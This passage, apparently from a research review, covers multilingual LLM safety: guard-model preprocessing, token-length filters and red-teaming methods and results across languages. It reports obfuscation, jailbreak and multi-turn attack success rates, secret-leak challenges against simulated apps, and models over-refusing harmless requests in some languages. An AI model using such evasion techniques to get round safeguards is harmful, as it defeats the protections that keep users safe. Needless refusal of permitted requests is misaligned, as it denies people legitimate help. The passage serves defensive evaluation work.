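Text cleaning tries to undo an edit before the text reaches a guard or main model, but each cleaning step can damage some texts while repairing others. One common step is Unicode normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same character to a single standard form. For example, "é" can be encoded as one code point or as an "e" followed by an accent. A stronger version, compatibility normalisation, also replaces stylistic variants such as extra-wide letters.

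| Cleaning step | Repair | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility normalisation | ｕｍｂｒｅｌｌａ → umbrella | 2⁵ → 25 |
| Replace look-alike letters | Cyrillic "а" in "umbrellа" → Latin "a" | роса (Russian for "dew") → poca |
| Remove invisible characters | "umbrella" with a hidden character inside → umbrella | 👩‍🔬 → 👩🔬 |
| Remove emoji | umb🌂rella → umbrella | "Where can I buy a 🌂?" → "Where can I buy a ?" |
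| Replace emoji with their names | "Where can I buy a 🌂?" → "Where can I buy a closed umbrella?" | umb🌂rella → umbclosed umbrellarella |

None of these steps removes an ordinary space, so "umb rella" stays split. A spelling corrector might repair it, but it could also wrongly change names, dialect words and romanised Hindi.

Some invisible characters belong in normal text. The woman scientist emoji in the table is made of a woman emoji and a microscope emoji, joined by a zero-width joiner. Sinhala uses the same character to form certain combined letters, including one in the "Sri" of Sri Lanka. Persian uses a zero-width non-joiner to stop letters within a word from connecting, as in می‌خواهم ("I want"). A safer rule would delete these characters only where they have no normal use, such as between two Latin letters.

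In tests by Cui and colleagues, replacing emoji with words roughly halved the number of the most harmful answers. But character-level cleaning can't undo other changes to a request's wording.

A company can send the cleaned text to the guard and the original to the main model, so that cleaning never distorts an ordinary user's question. The guard will then miss any meaning that the cleaning removed. Screening both versions prevents this, but it takes more computing and probably causes more false alarms.

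### Translating into English before screening

Another option is to translate every message into English and check it with an English guard model. Dan and colleagues report that this can compete with multilingual detection because English detectors are better developed. But translation errors carry over into the guard's decision, especially with dialects, mixed languages and words that have many grammatical forms. Translation software can also add toxic language or hide it.

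The results from Abdullahi and colleagues suggest an upper limit on how much translating conversations into English could help a guard model, because their English conversations were the originals. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.3% in English and 78.3% when everything was in an African language, so perfect translation would add 19 points, and real translation would add less. Llama Guard 3 scored only 50.2% in English, so translation can't make it a good guard for these policies.

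### Counting characters per token

Unusual text tends to break into many short tokens, so a simple count can reveal it. Zychlinski and Kainan propose a filter based on the average length of a token:

characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

A passage from "I have a dream" averages 4.79 characters per token in ordinary English (613 ÷ 128) and 2.09 with the letters shifted (613 ÷ 294). For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter flags any text that averages below 2.92, so it passes the original and flags the shifted version.

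The filter needs no extra model and sorted 99.8% of about 120,000 texts correctly with that tokenizer. The texts were English prompts and versions of them in Base64, binary code, reversed text, a letter-shift cipher and leetspeak.

Light edits are much harder to catch. If someone adds a space inside three words of the speech, and each word becomes four tokens instead of one, the average falls only to 616 ÷ 137 = 4.50. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest also checking the text in short stretches, such as five tokens at a time. That could expose a split word but also flag a rare surname that the tokenizer cuts into small pieces.

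Ordinary text in many languages has short tokens too. The researchers found that the filter was much worse at separating disguised English from normal Arabic or Chinese. They therefore run a second tokenizer, from the older and mostly English model GPT-2, and turn each of its tokens back into text separately. GPT-2 often splits a Chinese character across tokens, and each fragment comes back as at least one character. The three characters of 你好吗 ("How are you?") become six tokens and therefore at least six characters. If the result is longer than the original, the filter can treat the text as another script instead of disguised English. The researchers did not study disguised text in those scripts, such as reversed Chinese.

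This check doesn't help low-resource languages written in plain Latin letters, which GPT-2 handles without producing extra characters. The filter applies the same threshold to them as to English, and Zychlinski and Kainan derived that threshold from English prompts. The researchers' discussion of other languages is mostly about different scripts, so it doesn't show how often the filter would flag ordinary Wolof or Zulu.

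By a rough estimate, the filter might flag around half of ordinary Wolof messages on Qwen3. Serval found that Wolof needs 1.79 times as many tokens as English on Qwen3's tokenizer. If English also averages 4.79 characters per token there, and a Wolof translation is about as long as the original, Wolof averages 4.79 ÷ 1.79 = 2.68 characters per token, just below the filter's threshold of 2.69. If the translation were 10% longer, the average would rise to 2.94 and many more messages would pass.

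A developer could measure the normal range for each language and set separate thresholds, although the language of short or mixed messages is hard to identify. False alarms would also do less harm to Wolof speakers if the developer sent flagged messages to a stronger guard model instead of blocking them.

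## How multilingual red-teaming is carried out

Red-teaming means testing a model with difficult or hostile requests to find failures before others do. In a multilingual test, the team chooses languages and types of harm, prepares the requests, sends them to the model, judges the answers, checks the judges and reports the results. A mistake at any step can create a false gap in safety between languages or hide a real one. Governments now run such tests together, and their experience suggests that judging answers is at least as hard as translating requests.

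### Choosing languages and harms

Most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. That estimate comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry group of leading AI developers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers and found 111 languages across all the datasets, less than 2% of the world's total. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, while Burmese and Tagalog appeared in one each. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the best-resourced languages, and only 8% included a language with almost no digital text. The team searched for papers in May 2025, so the review misses newer tests.

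One of the best-known industry tests, AILuminate from the consortium MLCommons, covers 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

Since nobody can test every language thoroughly, the Forum suggests three tiers of coverage. Developers would test a model's full abilities in a few priority languages, chosen for their number of speakers, the presence of hostile groups, and variety in script and language family. They would test basic abilities in a second group of languages, and check that the model meets a minimum standard of safety in low-resource languages. Tests of deliberate attacks should cover more languages, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary users write in.

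Toxic language is the most common subject in the papers that Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues reviewed, and only 30% of the datasets explicitly include deliberate attacks. Many tests use the same list of harms for every country, but *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 categories for each country, based on that country's laws, institutions and online platforms.

For the most dangerous subjects, the Forum recommends measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. This requires a separate baseline for each language, because an answer that adds little to what an English speaker could find online might add much more for someone searching in a language with few technical sources.

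### Translating, adapting or writing the requests

A team can translate English requests literally, adapt them to local culture (often called transcreation), or use requests that native speakers wrote from scratch. The table shows how a harmless question might change for a Korean test.

| Method | Question in the test |
|---|---|
| English original | "Where do I report an umbrella I left on the London Underground?" |
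| Literal translation | The same question in Korean, still about London |
| Cultural adaptation | A question in Korean about an umbrella left on the Seoul subway |
| Native writing | A new question by a Korean speaker, perhaps about umbrella stands in Seoul |

Literal translation makes comparison with English easiest because everything except the language stays the same, but it keeps the original's assumptions about what is harmful. Wang and colleagues, who built XSafety by translation, acknowledge that their sentences may not represent harm in other cultures. Prompts written originally in the target language are the most realistic, but they have no English version to compare them with.

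Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, combined all three methods in a set of 45,000 items in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Serbian and Malay. For the native part, they collected harmful text from forums and social media, partly with the help of native speakers, and used guard models to filter it. For the adapted part, they followed four steps:

1. **Translate.** Google Translate or a language model produces a first version.
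2. **Estimate.** A language model checks whether the translation keeps the harmful intent and suits the local culture.
3. **Refine.** A language model rewrites translations that score too low.
4. **Review.** People check and correct the result.

The team checked 500 items in Bengali and Malay. Plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. The full process reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. The remaining errors in Bengali could matter when the differences between languages are small.

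LinguaSafe's results also show why a few languages can't represent a whole resource tier. On its overall vulnerability score, where lower is better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian, although LinguaSafe classes both as medium-resource. Some of this difference may come from the test items, because the native material differs between languages.

### When the translator refuses

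Language models often translate well, but their safety training can make them refuse to translate the most harmful requests. If the team drops those requests, the translated test becomes milder than the English one.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) describes translating seven English test sets into 11 languages, mostly with GPT-5-mini, and records the translations that failed. In the two sets that needed repair, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed at first. Some translators refused during the trial run, while other failures came from missing messages or broken formatting. The team retranslated the failed items from the English originals until only four remained, and reported those four as missing.

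A second check found that 1.2% of the translations that passed the first were still in English. Counting those as Bengali or Turkish would make a model's behavior in those languages look closer to its behavior in English than it is.

Checking whether a translation preserved the harm was harder. Of the requests that a judge model labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless after translation. But its labels matched the original ones for only 88.7% of the English requests, so many of these changes could be the judge's mistakes. The team has not yet published checks by bilingual people.

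### Changing the language and the setting separately

Cultural adaptation changes both the language and the subject of a request, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show which of them affected the model. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, separated the two. The researchers, from the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, built 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. Of these, 670 refer to particular places or institutions, and each comes in four versions:

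| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | original | adapted but not translated |
| Korean | translated but not adapted | translated and adapted |

The other 565 tasks have no local references, so they need only an English and a Korean version. Native Korean speakers translated and adapted the tasks, then translated them back into English to check the result. The team barred them from using AI tools. Each harmful request also has a harmless counterpart with similar keywords, to measure over-refusal.

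Most of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. On tasks without local references, the average harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean. Changing the setting from American to Korean lowered it by a further 4 points on average. In two of the models, however, the Korean setting clearly weakened the effect of the language.

The wording of the requests partly explains why this looks like the reverse of the translation results from 2023. Experts had refined many of the requests against American models, using role play and other ways to disguise their aim. Translation may spoil a disguise that depends on precise wording.

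When the researchers tested this by reducing every request to one or two plain sentences, the average difference between the languages shrank to about 0.9 points. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT-5.2 still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but the five general-purpose open models now complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. A team that tested only disguised requests would have concluded that Korean made those open models safer.

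Some models also refused up to twice as many of the harmless counterparts in Korean as in English. Extra refusals don't account for the whole difference, because 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean even when refusals were excluded.

Lee and colleagues note that an earlier Korean benchmark, CAGE, found that culturally adapted requests got past models' safeguards more often than direct translations did. CAGE used requests written by a language model and covered a wider range of harms. The effect of adaptation evidently depends on the requests, so a single test can't show whether adaptation makes models more or less safe.

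### Running the model

A team has to use the same settings in every language. It also has to decide whether it is testing the model alone or the finished product, with its guard models and other filters. The Forum recommends testing both. Suppose a model alone answers 10 of 100 harmful requests in English and 12 in Khmer, while the finished product answers 1 in English and 11 in Khmer. The model is almost as safe in Khmer as in English, but the product's filters hardly work in Khmer, so the team should improve them before giving the model more safety training.

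Most tests send one message and judge one reply. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, automated whole conversations. Their method, MM-ART, uses one language model to question another:

1. The questioning model writes an opening message in English, using examples by human testers as a guide.
2. Translation software puts the message into the test language.
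3. The model under test replies in that language.
4. The software translates the reply into English, and the questioning model writes the next message.
5. The exchange continues for five rounds, and a judge model reads the English version.

A team from Amazon tested six models in seven languages. After five rounds, 41% of the English conversations contained at least one unsafe answer, compared with 49% of those in Spanish, French and German, and 65% of those in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The team's paper reports 68% for the last group, but that is the average for Hindi and Japanese alone.

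The researchers then compared the effects of language and conversation length in the four larger models.

| Conversations with an unsafe answer | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

Going from one round in English to five in Japanese nearly tripled the rate (a 195% increase). If the effects of language and extra rounds had simply added up, the rate for five rounds in Japanese would have been 49% (21 + 13 + 15). The actual rate was higher, so testers who use only single messages in other languages, and hold long conversations only in English, could miss a serious weakness.

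However, the study counts a conversation as unsafe if any reply so far was unsafe, so the rate can't fall as rounds are added. Five unrelated messages would also give a model five chances to fail. The study didn't test unrelated messages for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the conversation itself.

Machine translation seems adequate for red-teaming in most of the languages tested. For opening messages from MultiJail, which has human translations, using machine translation instead changed the attack success rate by less than five percentage points. The effect was clearest in Bengali, where models gave fewer unsafe answers to the machine-translated messages. A machine-translated test may therefore slightly understate the danger in low-resource languages.

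### Judging the answers

The simplest judges label an answer safe or unsafe, but some harmful answers are much worse than others. Lee and colleagues give each request a list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about what the answer reveals. Each question has a weight from 1, for general information, to 3, for details that could lead directly to serious harm. A safe refusal scores zero. For other answers:

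risk score = 100 × weights of the questions answered "yes" ÷ weights of all the questions

Suppose a request has four questions with weights of 1, 1, 2 and 3. An answer that reveals one item of weight 1 and the item of weight 2 scores 100 × 3 ÷ 7 = 43. An answer that reveals only the item of weight 3 also scores 43, although it could be far more dangerous. The score is more informative than a simple label, but people still need to read the worst answers.

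Ning and colleagues use weights in a different way, to test whether a model recognises harmful text. They sort items into four levels, from harmless look-alikes to severe crimes. Missing one of the most severe items counts fully against the model. The two middle levels have weights of 0.8 and 0.6, so missing a borderline item counts less against it.

### Checking the judges

The choice of judge can change a result more than the choice of language. When Singhania and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the guard model Llama Guard 3, the measured attack success rate fell to between a quarter and a fifth of what it had been. They read samples and concluded that Llama Guard had missed many unsafe answers. Both judges ranked the groups of languages in the same order, so a weak judge may still help find the languages with the weakest protection, even if its percentages are far too low.

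A judge model also has to work in the language of the test. Lee and colleagues had two people label 1,489 items, and the two agreed on 94%. The team then compared 2,024 panels of three judge models with these human labels. The best panel for the original English requests had an F1 of 88% on them, but only 75% on the fully adapted Korean ones. The team chose a different panel, which scored between 78% and 86% on all four versions of the requests. The most accurate single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to judge more than a fifth of the items.

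The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test a grading model separately in each language and culture before relying on it. For high-risk subjects, it recommends that native speakers who are also experts in the field design and grade the tests. A chemist who doesn't know Thai may miss a dangerous detail in a Thai answer, and so may a Thai speaker who doesn't know chemistry. People with both skills are scarce, which limits how many languages a developer can test well.

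### Reporting results and keeping the test useful

A pooled safety score can hide that one model refuses too little in translation while another refuses too much. Al Sahili and colleagues ran their translated tests on two small open models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe XSTest requests in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B changed much less on unsafe requests, but its refusals of safe ones rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages.

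The Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often the judges disagreed. It also recommends keeping some test sets private and replacing them regularly. Developers may train on a public test, directly or through its translations, and this is harder to detect across many languages.

MultiJail may be becoming less useful as a test as it ages. In MM-ART, the models refused the opening message in 49% of conversations that began with a public MultiJail request, compared with 12% of those that began with a new message by a human tester. Developers may have trained their models on MultiJail or similar requests, but MultiJail's requests are also more direct, which could explain the difference.

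A multilingual test is harder to keep private because more people and services handle the text. A translator, a translation website or a labelling company could leak it. If the test is about weapons or cyberattacks, the leaked questions might contain dangerous information.

### The joint exercise led by Singapore

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the whole process. It describes a test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes mainly wanted to develop a shared method, and they regard the safety results as indicative.

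The partners tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set has 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's instructions or safety rules), 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Most come from AILuminate and a public collection of jailbreaks. The partners report more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, which native speakers wrote or checked. Some languages had only part of the set, with 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi.

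Singapore's team ran the models, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the partner institutes then reviewed the answers in their own languages. When a person and the judge disagreed, the person's label counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The partners don't say which model is which. Most languages scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. Japanese and Mandarin also fell behind, so the gap wasn't limited to languages with little training text.

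The models handled jailbreaks worst of the five categories, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaks. Results also varied greatly by type of jailbreak. In French, both models safely handled over 90% of one type but only 20% of another. The Cantonese and Farsi sets contained no jailbreaks, so their overall results aren't comparable with those of languages that had the full set.

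English did worse on privacy than some other languages, trailing the best one by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Reviewers often found that an English answer warned about privacy and then gave the information anyway.

People and the model judge disagreed mainly because the judge tended to accept answers that began with a warning, even when harmful advice followed.

| Language | Disagreement between people and the judge |
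|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| The other four | 5% or less |

In Japanese, the disagreement between the reviewers and the model judge was larger than the typical gap between English and other languages. If the partners had used only the model judge, they could not have told whether a 10-point difference came from the tested model or from the judge. The French figure may be less worrying than it looks, because the French reviewers and the judge agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases and differed more often over what counted as a refusal.

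Refusals take different forms in different languages. In Farsi, the models often began with an explanation or offered a legal alternative instead of saying "I can't help", perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite. The judge usually missed refusals that didn't come at the start of an answer.

Reviewers also found problems that a simple label would not show. One model replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts. One French answer passed as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the question. For the Canadian reviewer, a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* did not test for a copyright violation, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

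The partners list several limits. They ran the tests once per language, after checking in English and Japanese that repeated runs gave similar results. They tested only two models, and most languages had few reviewers. Farsi, for example, had only one, so nobody checked that reviewer's labels. Some translations kept foreign names, which created mixed-language text. The partners also put the jailbreaks' background instructions and the user's message into a single prompt, whereas real products usually keep them separate.

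The partners attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language to real differences in the answers. Differences between reviewers could account for some of the rest, so gaps of a few points between languages deserve little weight. The exercise is better evidence about the method, especially the need for human reviewers, than about the safety of current models.

### Singapore's challenges with human testers

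Automated tests cover only what their designers thought of, so Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has twice brought together people from across Asia to look for model failures in their own languages.

The first event, in November and December 2024, concerned stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* describes how 54 experts from nine countries tested four models in person and more than 300 people took part online. Before the event, experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology listed the main stereotypes in each country. IMDA then designed a scoring system to reward variety, trained people to label the answers, and analysed the results.

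IMDA asked the experts to write as ordinary users, not attackers. In half a day, they collected 1,335 biased answers, 86% of them after a single message. Questions with a positive slant were particularly effective at drawing out bias. For example, asking which Chinese city is the richest could produce a biased answer even if asking which is the poorest might not.

About 69% of the biased answers were in regional languages and 31% in English. IMDA doesn't report how many attempts testers made in each language, so these shares don't establish that the models were more likely to fail in regional languages. IMDA also notes that the testers' language skills affected the result. They may have written more prompts, or better ones, in their own language.

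The second event, in January 2026, measured success rates. IMDA (2026) brought more than 80 testers from 14 countries to Singapore to see whether AI apps would leak confidential data. Each of seven simulated apps contained a secret code, and testers scored points for getting the app to reveal it. They attempted the same seven challenges in English and in a regional language, such as Khmer, Lao or Filipino. The apps ran on either Google's open model Gemma 3 27B or an open version of it adapted for Southeast Asia.

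| Type of attempt | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Aim hidden in wording or dialect | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Unusual characters or tokens | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Politeness, authority or local customs | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Request presented as another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

IMDA concludes that the apps were more vulnerable in regional languages for most types of attempt. The evidence is strong for attempts that used unusual characters, which succeeded more than twice as often in regional languages as in English. It is weaker for the other types, since one worked about equally well in English and regional languages, and another worked better in English. Testers also tried the same challenges in both languages, so what they learned in one could have helped them in the other.

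The apps were also inconsistent, and the same message could fail once and succeed the next time. One tester needed 58 attempts in English but only one in a regional language, although a single success could be luck. IMDA recommends repeating each test because one refusal doesn't show that an app is secure.

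## Why safety scores for different languages can mislead

Even a careful test usually produces one attack success rate per language, and several unrelated factors can change that rate. The table shows how each would affect a model's result in Javanese.

| Possible cause | Effect on the attack success rate in Javanese |
|---|---|
| The model has weak safety training | Raises it, as in every other language |
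| The requests are hard to recognise as harmful | Raises it, as in every other language |
| Safety training carries over poorly to Javanese | Raises it |
| The translation is bad | Lowers it if the request becomes nonsense, but can raise it if the request becomes harmless and the model answers |
| The judge is unreliable | Raises or lowers it |
| The model doesn't understand the request | Usually lowers it |

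A model could get the same score in English and Javanese because it is equally safe in both, or because weaker refusal and weaker understanding in Javanese happen to cancel out.

### How a judge can create a gap

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the rate that an imperfect judge will report on average:

measured rate = share of harmful answers caught × true rate + share of other answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

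In one example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. However, it labels only 46% of the first model's answers as harmful, because it more often mistakes harmful answers for safe ones. It labels 60% of the second model's answers as harmful, because there it more often makes the opposite mistake.

The same thing can happen between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in both English and Yoruba. In English, the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others, so the measured rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.3%. In Yoruba, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 15%, so the measured rate is 0.70 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 20.5%. The model seems almost twice as dangerous in Yoruba, but most of the 20.5% comes from false alarms.

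A team that knows both error rates can calculate the true figure: (20.5 − 15) ÷ (70 − 15) = 10%. To measure those error rates, it needs people to label a sample of answers in each language.

### An exam model for safety

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate some of these causes. (They are not the team behind SelfGrader.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of exam results. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a correct answer is a safe one:

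P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is zero and approaches 1 as x grows.

| Term | What it stands for | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safe the model is in general | Model |
| δ (delta) | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language | Model and language |
| β (beta) | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
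| γ (gamma) | How much harder the language makes requests in general | Language |
| τ (tau) | How much harder this request is in this language, beyond γ | Request and language |
| α (alpha) | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. For a request with α = 1 and β = 0.5 and a model with θ = 2, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2 − 0.5) = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. In a second language with δ = 0, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7, the probability falls to σ(2 − 1.5) = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62.

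A model with δ = −1 would also score 0.62 if γ and τ were zero. One result can't distinguish these cases, but a large table of results can. If nearly all models do worse on nearly all requests in Javanese, the cause is probably γ. If only one model does worse, the cause is probably δ. If many models fail on the same request only in Javanese, the cause is probably τ.

The formula alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising γ has the same effect as raising every τ by the same amount. The team therefore picked 40 requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held their τ close to zero. In simulations with realistic changes in difficulty, 2.5% to 27% of the requests picked this way did change in difficulty, depending on how common such changes were. This makes the estimates of γ and τ less certain than the counts of unsafe answers.

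τ also isn't a cause in itself. It collects whatever is peculiar to one request in one language, which could be a mistranslation, an unfamiliar cultural reference or an error by the judge.

### When English is the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 MultiJail prompts ten times, producing 1.9 million replies in ten languages. GPT-5.2 judged the replies. In a sample of 300, its judgments matched one researcher's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

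English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five. None of the 22 came from OpenAI or Google, and GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Grok had by far the highest rates of unsafe responses.

| Unsafe answers | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 Grok configurations | 22.0% | 12.3% |
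| Eight without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Eight with reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% |

Different settings of one model behave much alike, so the 22 configurations aren't independent evidence. When the team used one configuration per model, English was the least safe language in 6 of 16. The count also doesn't show how much the languages differed. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so a few requests could have made English its worst language.

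The team repeated the test with XSafety, using 53 of the configurations and one answer per prompt. English was again the least safe language in 22 of them, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. This is good evidence that the reversal isn't peculiar to MultiJail or Grok. It also means that which models show the reversal depends partly on the choice of requests.

### Could Grok simply have misunderstood?

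Grok might look safer in Bengali because it failed to understand the requests. To check, the team had GPT-4.1 mini look for replies that showed a failure to understand the language, then left those out.

| Grok | Replies showing incomprehension | Unsafe answers, before | Unsafe answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
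| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The reported overall incomprehension rate is 2.2%, which matches the average for the three low-resource languages without English. Correcting for incomprehension hardly changes the gap.

The check probably missed some misunderstandings. The researchers told GPT-4.1 mini to accept any reply that engaged with the content, so a fluent answer to a misread question could pass. But about 30% of the Javanese replies would have to be misunderstandings to bring the Javanese rate up to the English one, more than seven times as many as the check found. The researchers also read 300 pairs of replies from the models that were least safe in English. The English replies complied in detail, while the replies in low-resource languages were short refusals. Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for Grok's results.

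### How much bad translation matters

Deng and colleagues hired native speakers to translate MultiJail. But when native speakers rated all 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, they found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, about 11% in total.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but poor translations matter more for individual requests. Six of the 50 highest τ values among the rated translations came from poor ones, while about two would be expected by chance. In one case, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming up a car in Bengali, and 57% of the replies counted as unsafe. But τ for the same request was almost as high in Thai, where the translation was not among those rated poor, so mistranslation can't fully explain the result.

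The team also looked at 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme τ values. In 12 of them, native speakers saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to American social security numbers. Such mismatches are a plausible cause of the extreme values, but the sample is small. Nobody rated the Swahili or Javanese translations by hand, and those two languages had the largest shares of requests that were harder than in English.

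Some of the English originals are doubtful too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that refuses this request is scored as safe, although the refusal is unhelpful. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in another well-known test, where one of the "harmful" requests asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

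### What the reversal does to the usual account

If safety training happens mostly in English and carries over imperfectly to other languages, English should be the best-protected language. GPT's results on MultiJail fit this pattern, but Grok's don't. Light safety training in English could explain why Grok has little advantage in English, but not why it refuses more often in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues don't identify a mechanism, though they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

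Other results show that English isn't always safest. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse in English than in six other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), attacks on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters succeeded 11.9% of the time in English, 5.0% in Amharic and 1.7% in Czech. Attacks on Olmo, another open model, succeeded less often in English (4.1%) than in Czech (11.3%).

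Mismatched generalisation remains a good explanation for many failures outside English, but developers can't use it to determine which language is weakest in a particular model. A company that assumes English is safest and runs only translated tests could miss worse failures in English.

### Counting only requests that were safe in English

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, separated the effect of translation from a model's general weakness more simply. Migone tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and counted a translated request only if the English version had received a safe answer. On average, between 21.9% and 44.4% of these requests received an unsafe answer in translation.

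An invented example with 100 requests shows how this conditioned rate differs from the raw one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 20 | 50 |
| Unsafe in translation | 38 | 55 |
| Safe in English but unsafe in translation | 24 | 15 |
| Raw rate in translation | 38% | 55% |
| Increase over English | 18 points | 5 points |
| Conditioned rate | 24 of 80 = 30% | 15 of 50 = 30% |

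Model A is safer by the raw rate, Model B has the smaller increase, and the conditioned rates are equal. All three figures are correct. The raw rate matters most to someone who writes only in the second language, while the conditioned rate is the chance that an attempt that failed in English will succeed when translated.

The conditioned rate can also mislead, because it is based on a different set of requests for each model. Model B's 50 are likely to be the easiest ones, since it failed the rest even in English. Suppose Model A also answered those 50 safely in English, but answered 10 of them unsafely in translation. On these shared requests, Model A's rate is 20% and Model B's is 30%, so the models are no longer tied.

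Migone calculated the conditioned rate in three ways that should estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method. The ranking is therefore unreliable, though the study is still good evidence that safe behaviour in English often fails to carry over to other languages.

Random variation can also inflate the rate. If a model gave unsafe answers to a random 20% of requests in every language, then 20% of the requests it had answered safely in English would get unsafe answers in translation, even though language had no effect. Asking the same questions in English a second time would show how much of the 21.9% to 44.4% comes from chance.

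Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe an earlier analysis of the same experiment, and Welo Data (2026) announced that Migone would present the research. The company sells multilingual testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps. It used machine translation, checked a sample of the translations, and graded the answers automatically. The company found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones, and linked this to a shortage of training data.

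Migone's newer analysis makes that explanation less certain. Most models were weak in much the same language families, but those families also tended to have more broken translations, so the effect of language family is hard to separate from the effect of translation errors. However, models differed somewhat in which families they were weakest in, and those differences held up in every check.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

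Human reviewers can judge directly whether a model understood a request. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They adapted 172 of the requests from existing collections and wrote the other 228 about Nigerian settings. Two native speakers per language labelled the replies for harm and for whether the model had understood the request. The published rates come from a 30% sample, or about 120 replies per model and language.

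| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 92% |
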